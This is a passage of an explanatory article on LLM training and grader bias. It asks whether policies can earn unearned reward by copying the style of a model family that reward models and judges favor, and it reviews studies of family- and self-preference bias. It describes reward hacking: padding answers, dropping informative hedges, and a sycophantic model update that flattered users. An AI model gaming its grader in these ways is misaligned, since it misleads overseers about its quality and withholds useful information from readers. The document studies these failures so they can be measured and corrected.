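# Imitating a Favored Model's Style as a Hidden Route to Reward Hacking

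## How language models are graded and trained, and the claim in question

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of documents to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model has wide knowledge but no settled way of answering people, so in a second phase, called post-training, developers make good responses more probable and bad ones less so. A computer can often check the quality of responses in mathematics and programming. No such check exists for a summary, a letter or advice about a rash, and people cannot read the huge number of responses that training produces, so developers have another model do the grading. Most language models now go through training of this kind, according to *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a benchmark for such graders by Frick, Li and colleagues.

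Some of these graders score the outputs of certain model families (lines of models from one developer, such as Llama, Qwen, GPT or Claude) higher than their quality warrants. Other models trained against such graders might learn to imitate the favored family's style and earn higher scores without becoming any better.

### Reward models and judges

A grader is either a reward model or a judge. A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to output a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a mark for the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes an early version at scale: a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every pair within a ranking became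 a training example. The reward model then learns to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers the first response. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

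The formula has no term for the labeler's reasons. A labeler who picks a response because it is correct supplies the same data point as one who picks it because it is neatly laid out. *Lecture 8* of an online course on training from human feedback notes that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and more into one number. A surface feature that often accompanies good answers in the data can therefore earn reward by itself. The data are also noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose choices they had not been trained on about 70% of the time.

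A judge is a general language model prompted to grade responses. The developer gives it a question and one or more responses, often with a list of criteria, and asks for a score or a winner. It needs no preference pairs of its own, and its leanings come from its general training. The two kinds of grader perform about equally well. On the hard prompts in the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, GPT-4o, acting as a judge, agreed with human voters on 67.7% of pairs, and the best reward model agreed on 66.6%. Saying that a grader "prefers" or "favors" a response means only that it scores the response higher.

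### From scores to a changed model

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The simplest way to use a grader is best-of-N selection, which does not change the policy itself. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the highest-scoring one goes to the user or into the next round of training data. With N at 64, a common experimental setting, even a slight bias in the grader can affect the choice among many candidates.

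Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the policy itself, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can do this without fitting a separate reward model. Each step raises the log probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. A grader still affects training when it, rather than a person, chooses the preferred response. Frick and colleagues tested this setup with 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts, all drawn from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained nine copies of the model that differed only in which of nine reward models had picked the preferred responses. In 12,190 blind human votes, five of the copies did better than the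 original, and the other four did about as well or slightly worse.

In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses during training, receives a reward for each, and shifts probability toward what scored well. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy's starting point. The second term is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, so it grows as the policy comes to favor responses that the starting model found unlikely, and $\beta$ sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having it: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring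 answers.

One widely used algorithm of this sort is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Older methods train a second large model, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect on a prompt. GRPO replaces the critic with a group of responses to the same question. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's own reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If a policy writes sixteen correct responses to an easy question and the grader responds only to correctness, the scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. If the grader also responds to tone, the scores differ, and tone alone determines which responses the training reinforces. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a small difference in reward can affect training as much as a large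 one.

Distillation works without a grader. Developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a larger or better one, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, and the training signal does not separate the teacher's knowledge from its style. Many developers distill first and then apply reinforcement learning, so the student may already write like its teacher when grading begins.

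### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward, which is a stand-in for quality, without raising quality itself. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of the same course that an over-optimized policy scores better on new prompts as well as old ones, but its score no longer tracks what people wanted. He describes an experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment and labeled data for much smaller reward models. The researchers then trained policies against only the small models. The scores the small models gave kept rising, while the score the large model gave rose for a while, peaked and fell.

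Length is the familiar example. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in three settings. In two of them, the improvement disappeared when only responses of similar length were compared, so the policy had mostly learned to write more. Graders' preference for length is only partly an error, since people often do prefer longer answers, which read as more thorough. Frick and colleagues tested a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judges responses by length alone. It agreed with human voters on 59.8% of hard prompts, beating five trained reward models, but it averaged only 46% at telling correct answers from wrong ones, which is worse than chance. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls features of this kind partially informative about quality. That is a large part of why they are hard to remove, since a grader that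 ignored length entirely would lose some real information.

### What counts as style

Style covers the features of a response that can change while its content stays the same, such as format, tone, sentence rhythm, and habitual wording. One can identify these features by rewriting the response with the same content and seeing what changed.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length in *One Bias After Another*. They had a language model lengthen correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the result, then compared both versions with wrong answers. An older reward model chose the correct answer far more often when it was long. Several newer models, trained not to reward padding, chose it more often when it was short, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Both versions were equally correct,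 so the difference came from their form.

The test is harder to apply when form helps the reader. If a recipe written as one long paragraph is split into numbered steps, the ingredients, temperatures and times stay the same, so the numbering counts as style under the test. But it also improves the recipe, because a cook can find their place again after looking at the pan. Lambert reports the same effect in three pairs of open models, compared before and after preference training. After training, the models' answers kept the same facts but put the definition first and split the rest into headers and numbered lists, which made them easier to use. A grader that rewards numbering in a recipe is rewarding quality, but it gives too much reward if it raises the score by the same amount for a numbered list in reply to a yes-or-no question. A gain in reward that comes from style is therefore a hack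 only to the extent that the style doesn't help the reader.

Hedging is harder to classify, because the same words can be either content or style. If a model writes "I'm not entirely sure" mostly where it tends to be wrong, the phrase carries information, and deleting it changes the content. If the model puts the phrase in front of everything, it is only a habit of style. Telling which requires comparing the hedges with the model's actual accuracy over many responses. Graders seem to handle hedging badly. Fein and colleagues added an expression of doubt to otherwise identical answers, and all five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer without the doubt to the same answer with it. When the correct answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. A policy that dropped its informative hedges would gain reward from these graders,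 and the change would look like one of tone even though readers had lost information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

### The claim, in five premises

The claim that a model can gain reward by imitating a favored family's style rests on five premises.

1. **Graders favor some families beyond their quality.** The favored family may be the grader's own, and Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found extra support of that kind from judges in all four open families they tested. It may also be another family whose outputs were common in the grader's training data.
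2. **The excess depends on surface features that another model can copy.** Relatives may share a way of writing. They may also share habits of reasoning or ideas about what a good answer contains, a possibility that *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of judges that rank medical answers, leaves open. Copying the tone would not bring those along.
3. **Training raises the probability of those features.** Distillation could do it by direct copying. Reinforcement learning could do it only if the policy already writes that way some of the time, since it can reward only responses that the policy actually produces.
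4. **Reward rises while quality does not.** If the student copies good habits along with the manner, the higher reward is partly or wholly deserved.
5. **If many developers use related graders, models converge.** This is a claim about the whole field, and models could grow alike for other reasons, such as training on the same documents.

The claim that a single model makes a hidden gain depends on premises 1 to 4 all being true. Evidence that models' styles are converging cannot replace any of these premises, because models might converge on a style that is better for readers.

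Fein and colleagues come closest to stating this idea in published work. They found weak correlations between reward and how typical a response is of a particular model, and warned that such rewards could push training toward "familiar" phrasing instead of quality. In the case they describe, the reward model is biased toward the style of the policy's own base model, so the policy gets inflated reward from the start without needing to imitate another model. They present this as an implication of their measurements on reward models and did not examine how training changes a policy.

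If the full chain does operate, it would be hard to notice. A developer can catch padding with a word count, but a strong model's style is harder to flag because people associate it with good answers. When a small model begins to open with a direct answer, qualify its claims in the right places and organize its points as a leading model does, its developer has good reason to be pleased, since a small model that had really learned from the leading one would look the same. If the developer then measures progress with a judge that has the same bias as the training reward, the results will also show improvement. A different kind of failure got past OpenAI's checks in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything users told it, then withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts that offline benchmarks had looked good and users in comparison tests had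 preferred the new version. Expert testers had said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have supported their concern.

Training makes higher-scoring responses more probable. If responses in the favored style score slightly higher for the same content, the policy will produce more of them. This kind of reward hacking doesn't require the policy to intend to cheat, or to have any representation of the grader or the model family it comes to resemble.

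## Favoring a model family, and how to tell it from deserved preference

Suppose a Qwen judge prefers an answer from another Qwen model to one from a Yi model. The Qwen answer may simply be better. If it isn't, the judge may be biased toward text from its own family. Researchers call a judge's bias toward its own answers self-preference, and a judge can have it without being biased toward other models in its family. A judge that can see the models' names may also be responding to the name "Qwen" rather than to the text.

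The premise is that graders favor some model families' text more than its quality warrants. It concerns unlabeled text because a policy can learn to write like another model, but the developer decides what label, if any, the grader sees.

### Names on the answers

Model names have large effects on a judge's scores when the judge can see them. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), three commercial models judged blog posts with true labels, false labels and no labels. The label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model had written the post, and false labels shifted preferences by as much as 50 percentage points.

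A judge can react to a label that names no model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 story ideas from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, so that no judge would see prose by another model. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. With quality matched, selections labeled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than those labeled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports a small, persistent bias from author labels in filenames, with judges scoring a text higher under a person's name than under a language model's. It also reports another bias, which varied with the context and was often larger.

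Developers can avoid most bias from model names by hiding them, and a reward model normally receives only a prompt and a response. Preferences for names can distort a published ranking, but they are weak evidence about what happens in training.

### Comparing judges instead of candidates

Hiding the names leaves the harder problem of separating bias from quality. Awuni and colleagues studied this problem using four open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge, which compared answers from all six pairs of families on 194 prompts. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, because many judges favor whichever answer comes first. The total was 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so self-preference cannot explain the results.

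The basic quantity is support, $P(j,c)$, the average score that judge family $j$ gives candidate family $c$. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5. If the judge picks different winners when the order of the two responses is swapped, the pair counts as a tie.

A simple test for bias compares a judge's average score for its own family with its average for the others. Among the four families Awuni and colleagues studied, the gap between these scores mostly reflected which family wrote better answers. It had a correlation of 0.95 with ability, which they estimated by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the win records. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620. Each comparison divides one point between two candidates, so a judge's four averages add up to 2, and the other families received 0.460 on average. The gap of 0.160 looks like a strong bias, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest in the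 panel. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501, which looks like no bias, but Yi's answers were the weakest.

A little algebra shows why. Support splits into three parts:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is the general strength of candidate $c$, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support that judge $j$ in particular gives it. By construction the strengths add up to zero across candidates, and the extras add up to zero across candidates for each judge and across judges for each candidate. So if family $f$ has strength $b_f$, the other three have an average strength of $-b_f/3$, and the same holds for the extras. Comparing candidates under one judge therefore gives

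$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

and the strength $b_f$ stays in the result. The remedy is to hold the candidate fixed and compare judges:

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

Every term on the left now contains the same $b_f$, so it cancels. The question becomes whether the Qwen judge gives Qwen's answers more support than the other judges give those same answers.

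| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Gap between candidates, same judge | Gap between judges, same candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Qwen and Yi are at opposite ends of the first measure, but on the second both have a lift of 7.6 percentage points. Lifts range from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The correlation between lift and ability is −0.24.

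The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues tried 72 combinations of prompts, judge sizes and rules for ties, and the average lift was positive in all of them but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge cut the average lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points. Position bias also hides some of the effect. In 55.4% of pairs, the judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. A judge choosing at random would change only half the time, so the Gemma judge was mainly following position. Counting those pairs as ties cancels the position bias, but it also discards any family preference in them. Among pairs where the judge chose the same answer in both orders, the average lift was 21.1 points, but the Qwen judge supplied far more of those pairs than the Gemma judge did, so this isn't a better estimate.

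Comparing judges controls for strengths that all four judges recognize but not for those that only the related judge recognizes, so Awuni and colleagues also collected human labels. Three researchers in language processing labeled 400 pairs of answers without knowing which family had written which answer. The team excluded one annotator under criteria it had set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. In a regression on the usable pairs, a shared family had a coefficient of 0.370, which multiplies the odds of support by about 1.45. Adding the human verdict should have lowered the coefficient if related judges were simply better at spotting quality that people also see, but it rose slightly, to 0.382. The check is rough because the two annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs and could have missed small differences in quality.

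### Do Llama judges favor Llama?

An earlier study reached a different answer for one of these families. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 responses from nine models and had three people rate each response on criteria such as helpfulness and correctness. The same nine models then acted as judges. The researchers explained each judge's score with a regression:

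$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own response}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{relative's response}] + \eta_d + \epsilon$$

In this formula $S$ is the human score, $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, $\beta_j$ is how closely the judge follows the human scores, and $\eta_d$ adjusts for the criterion. The terms in square brackets equal 1 when the description applies and 0 otherwise. A judge's own responses don't count as a relative's, so $\gamma_j$ captures self-preference and $\lambda_F$ captures family preference. (This $\gamma_j$ is unrelated to the $\gamma_{jc}$ above.)

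GPT and Claude judges gave models in their own family higher scores than the human ratings warranted. Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B scored its own responses too low, mostly on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude results held when the researchers controlled for length and when they replaced the human scores with scores from other judges. The regression assumes that judges and people would score responses the same way apart from the bias being measured. If GPT judges score a certain layout higher than people do, and GPT models use it often, the regression counts the difference as family preference. This matters less for reward hacking than for a study of family bias, because a policy that copied the layout would still get the extra score.

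Awuni and colleagues found a lift of 3.4 points for Llama, while Spiliopoulou and colleagues found none. The studies used different versions, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3, and different grading methods. The first had judges choose between two answers. The second had them score each answer alone, and most of those scores fell in a narrow band near the top of the scale.

The choice of baseline may matter more than either of these. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared each judge with people, while Awuni and colleagues compared it with the other judges, which had biases of their own. A Llama judge with no family preference can appear to have one if the Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges each give their own family an extra amount $\delta$. In a pairwise contest, that extra comes out of the other three families' support, so each of those judges gives Llama $\delta/3$ less than it otherwise would, and the neutral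 judge appears to favor Llama by $\delta/3$. The lifts for the other three families imply a $\delta$ of about 6.4 points, so a neutral Llama judge would show a lift of about 2.1. That is well within the 95% interval of 0.7 to 6.0 for the measured lift of 3.4. Llama judges may therefore have had little or no family preference in both studies. The lifts for Qwen, Gemma and Yi are too large to arise this way.

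A family's lift also doesn't carry over reliably from one task to another. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) made the same kind of comparison on feedback about short stories, holding the candidate fixed and varying the judge. Compared with the other judges, Gemma's judge scored its relatives 3.8 points higher and Llama's scored its relatives 2.6 points higher, but Qwen's scored its relatives 2.8 points lower. The sign for Qwen is the reverse of the one Awuni and colleagues found, though with three judges and no confidence intervals, these numbers are only suggestive.

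Comparing different judges' scores for the same candidate can mislead when judges score candidates separately, because some judges are more lenient than others. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 grade descriptions of small parts of neural networks. GPT-5.4's descriptions got 0.48 from the GPT judge and 0.58 from the Gemini judge. The Gemini judge also gave higher scores to Claude and Gemini descriptions, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the GPT judge was biased against its own work. Pairwise contests cancel differences in leniency because every judge has the same number of points to give. With separate scores, researchers have to remove these differences, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues do with $\delta_j$. The circuit study found no consistent advantage for either judge's own family.

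### Grading against a known answer

Human ratings and other judges are both imperfect measures of quality. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) avoided them where they could by using tasks that a program can check. They studied rubric grading, in which a judge gives a yes or no on each item of a list of criteria. The checkable tasks came from IFEval, which contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which contains programming problems with tests. Twelve models served as both writers and judges.

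The measure is the rate at which a judge passes criteria that a response failed, calculated for models related to the judge and divided by the same rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no family preference. On programming problems the ratio was 1.2 for both Llama 4 judges, about 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 11.9 for GPT-5. On IFEval all twelve ratios were above 1, but most were so close to 1 that the difference could be chance. Judges can therefore favor related models even when the criteria have a definite right answer.

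The GPT-5 figure should be interpreted carefully. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, so the ratio divides one small error rate by an even smaller one. Strong models also tend to make subtler mistakes, and a judge might miss a related model's mistakes only because they are hard to see. Pombal and colleagues tested this on GPT-5's verdicts on its own code, where the ratio was 20.2. They grouped the responses by how often all twelve judges graded them correctly, then recalculated the ratio for each group. It fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, so difficulty explained part of the gap but not most of it.

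The pattern changed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria that no program can check. Here the reference was a majority vote of five large judges from different families. GPT-5 still overrated models from its own family, with a ratio of 1.37. The Llama judges, which had been lenient with their family's code, were stricter with its medical advice than with that of unrelated models, with ratios of 0.72 and 0.78. The Claude judges were also slightly stricter with their own family, although they had favored it in the data of Spiliopoulou and colleagues. Family preference therefore depends on the task as well as the judge, so a developer who wants to know whether a grader has it needs to measure it on the prompts used in training.

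On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges chose between two responses than when they scored a single response or checked it against criteria. Many training pipelines use graders to choose the better of two responses for DPO.

### Familiar wording and shared mistakes

A judge could favor a family's text for its style, its content, or both. To look for clues, Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability each judge assigned to each token of the responses. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for responses from the judge's own family and −1.38 for those from other families, so its own family's tokens were about twice as likely on average. When the researchers added this advantage to their regression, the coefficient for a shared family fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%.

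The regression does not show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. In this type of regression, adding a variable can shrink a coefficient for purely mathematical reasons. A third factor could also make a text both easy to predict and highly rated. And a judge may find a text predictable because of its phrasing, or because it makes points in the order the judge would have. The measure covered only the first 400 characters of each response, where a model's habitual openings have the most influence.

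In a more direct test of style, Awuni and colleagues converted responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meaning and manner close together, and found that similarity did not predict support (p = 0.91). However, embeddings of this kind mostly capture what a text is about and barely capture whether it uses headings, lists or hedges. The result counts against an effect of broad resemblance in meaning and tone, but it does not test the effect of those specific habits.

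Pombal and colleagues approached the same question by comparing a judge's own outputs with others that were equally predictable to the judge. Self-preference persisted, which suggests that familiarity does not fully explain it. Among the most predictable quarter of programming answers, judges wrongly passed their own failures about 1.5 times as often as those of other models. Similarly, in the regression by Awuni and colleagues, a smaller family effect remained after they accounted for likelihood.

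Shared mistakes are a likely source of the rest. If two related models both misread a programming problem in the same way, one will write a faulty solution and the other will pass it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of similarity directly. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing else in common, so plain agreement is a poor measure. Theirs subtracts what accuracy alone would produce:

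$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means complete agreement.

The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions twice, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this preference is deserved, since capable judges resemble capable models. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation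 was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained significant for every judge, including the three Llama judges. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a large Llama model correct on 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

This matters for the larger claim because a policy that copied only a family's tone would not pick up its mistakes, and would miss any reward that depends on them. A model distilled from the family might pick up both the tone and the mistakes. Graders can favor distilled models as they favor related models, an effect known as preference leakage. Developers' names are therefore an imperfect guide to which models are related.

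Chae and colleagues removed style altogether in a study of story ideas by showing the judges only prewritten sentences. With the labels hidden, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but most of the gap came from real differences between the selections. Two judges also gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. With those two excluded and quality and leniency controlled for, self-preference was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale. A classifier could still identify the model behind a selection about half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance, so recognizable choices weren't enough to produce self-preference. The prose that usually comes with them may produce it. But picking items from a list involves no reasoning that could go wrong, so the experiment removed shared mistakes as well as style.

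### Reward models that overrate a kind of model

All of these results concern judges. For reward models, the main evidence comes from Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, who compared reward scores with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

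$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\mathrm{Elo}_B - \mathrm{Elo}_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. If a reward model's scores imply that it wins 90% of the time, the reward model overrates it. Zhu and colleagues express the error as a mismatch degree:

$$\mathrm{MD} = \frac{|\hat{P} - P|}{\max(P,\, 1-P)}$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the share of wins that the reward model implies and $P$ is the share that the Elo ratings imply. In the example this is (0.90 − 0.64)/0.64, or about 0.41. The denominator is the largest error possible for that pair, so the measure runs from 0 to 1.

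Zhu and colleagues scored answers from a range of models with five reward models. Scores generally rose with Elo, but a few models scored far above their rating. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B given extra preference training with a method called SimPO. Its Elo rating was 1216 and GPT-4o-mini's was 1272, so people should prefer it to GPT-4o-mini about 42% of the time. One reward model, Skywork, had a mismatch of 0.639 on this pair, which implies that it preferred the SimPO model about 79% of the time. Language-model judges made a similar error. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, which uses such a judge, the SimPO model had a win rate of 72.4%, while GPT-4o, with an Elo rating of 1285, had 57.5%.

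Most of this mismatch isn't a preference for Gemma. Ordinary Gemma-2-9b-it, without the extra training, had a mismatch of only 0.155 against the same opponent. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 models on the leaderboard, many of the top 60 were small, preference-optimized models from several developers. They concluded that reward models favor a class of models with similar training methods or data. A policy could still gain by imitating that class, though it need not be a family in the usual sense.

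A less comfortable reading of the same result is that the high scores come from reward hacking, with no original favorite whose style the others copied. Preference optimization makes a model produce more of whatever its training labels favored. If a related reward model chose those labels, the overrated models would score well because they have already learned to produce what graders of this type reward.

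Human votes are also a flawed standard for measuring style bias, because voters have style biases too, as their preference for longer answers shows. The mismatch degree measures only how far a reward model departs from human preferences, so it can miss biases that people and the model share. If both overvalue bold headings by the same amount, for example, the mismatch degree is zero.

To correct the overrating, Zhu and colleagues add a constant $\Delta$ to every score that the overrated model receives. They choose $\Delta$ so that the average win probability comes as close as possible to the one from Elo:

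$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(s_i^{O} + \Delta - s_i^{R}\big) \approx P(O)$$

Here $s_i^{O}$ and $s_i^{R}$ are the scores of the overrated model and a reference model on prompt $i$. $\Delta$ is negative for an overrated model. The adjusted scores determine which answer is labeled better in pairs from 20,000 prompts, and the reward model trains on those pairs.

Skywork's mismatch on the original pair fell from 0.639 to 0.03. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, where the better answer may be written in a plainer style than the worse one, rose from 68.7% to 73.9% for chat and from 69.9% to 71.5% overall. Training on the same pairs without relabeling raised overall accuracy only to 70.0%, so the improvement came from the relabeling rather than the additional data. The reward model that started with the smallest mismatch gained nothing. Training directly on 55,000 human votes lowered overall accuracy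 to 60.4% and left a mismatch of 0.459. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of votes that involve the overrated models.

The correction also helped a policy. Zhu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, one on pairs that the original Skywork model had labeled and one on pairs with corrected labels. Training raised the more lenient IFEval score for following instructions from 72.1% to 72.3% with the original labels and to 74.5% with the corrected ones. The policy therefore improved less when the grader overrated one model. Few studies of family preference report an effect on a trained policy, but this one concerns how well the policy followed instructions, not whether it began to write like the overrated model.

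Generative graders can show this bias too. Zhu and colleagues had several of them choose between the SimPO model and DeepSeek-V3 on 1,000 prompts. Skywork-Critic, a judge specially trained on preference data, picked the SimPO model 662 times. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason with reinforcement learning, picked it 233 and 213 times, close to what the Elo ratings predict. Graders that reason at length may be less prone to this bias, though two models are too few to be sure.

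The relabeled pairs suggest what the reward model had been rewarding. Under Skywork's original labels, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones, and bold text 1.25 times as often. After the correction, the ratios were 0.61 and 0.87, so both features were now more common in the rejected answers. Zhu and colleagues infer that a preference for a model is largely a preference for patterns in its writing, most of them too subtle to list. The emoji figures support this less than they appear to, because the correction lowers the score of every answer from the overrated model, good or bad. Any feature that model uses more than its rival will therefore become more common in rejected answers, whether or not it had ever earned reward.

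## Whether style is what the grader rewards

Researchers cannot test the patterns in a model's writing one by one if most are too subtle to list. Fein and colleagues instead use language models' token probabilities to estimate how typical a response is of a particular model, then check whether reward models score more typical responses higher. They call a correlation between typicality and reward "model-style reward sensitivity". This method covers a model's whole manner of writing but cannot separate style from content. Other researchers pick a feature, such as bold text or flattery, and rewrite responses to try to change only that feature. This separates style from content better, but the features tested may not be specific to any one model family.

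### How typical a response is of one model

A language model can assign a probability to every token of a text, including a text that it didn't write. Fein and colleagues add up the log probabilities that model $m$ assigns to the tokens of response $y$ and divide by the length of the response in bytes:

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)} \sum_{t} \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the scores comparable between models that cut text into tokens differently. On its own, $s_m$ doesn't capture any model's style, because a plain sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris" is probable under all of them. So the researchers subtract the median score from a panel of other models:

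$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \underset{p \neq m}{\text{median}}\; s_p(y \mid x)$$

In an example with made-up numbers, a 200-byte response about why leaves change color has a total log probability of −50 under model M, so $s_M$ is −50/200 = −0.25. Its scores under nine other models are −0.27, −0.29, −0.30, −0.31, −0.33, −0.34, −0.36, −0.40 and −0.45. Their median is −0.33, so $\Delta s_M$ is +0.08, and each byte is on average about 8% more probable under M than under the middle model of the panel. A second response scores −0.20 under M and has a panel median of −0.20. It is more probable per byte under M than the first response, but its $\Delta s_M$ is zero because it is just as probable under the middle model, so it is not especially typical of M.

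The last step is to rank all the responses by $\Delta s_m$, rank them again by reward, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Which models' text earns reward

Fein and colleagues used ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They took 2,400 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, from a dataset that pairs prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, with answers from 24 language models. Five reward models each scored all 4,800 answers. Three are from the Skywork series and share a training pipeline but were built from different language models. The fourth is a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older one based on DeBERTa, a small model.

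The table gives the correlation between reward and typicality. Each value has a margin of error of 0.02 to 0.03.

| Text typical of | Allen AI (Llama 8B) | Skywork (Llama 8B) | Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
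| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
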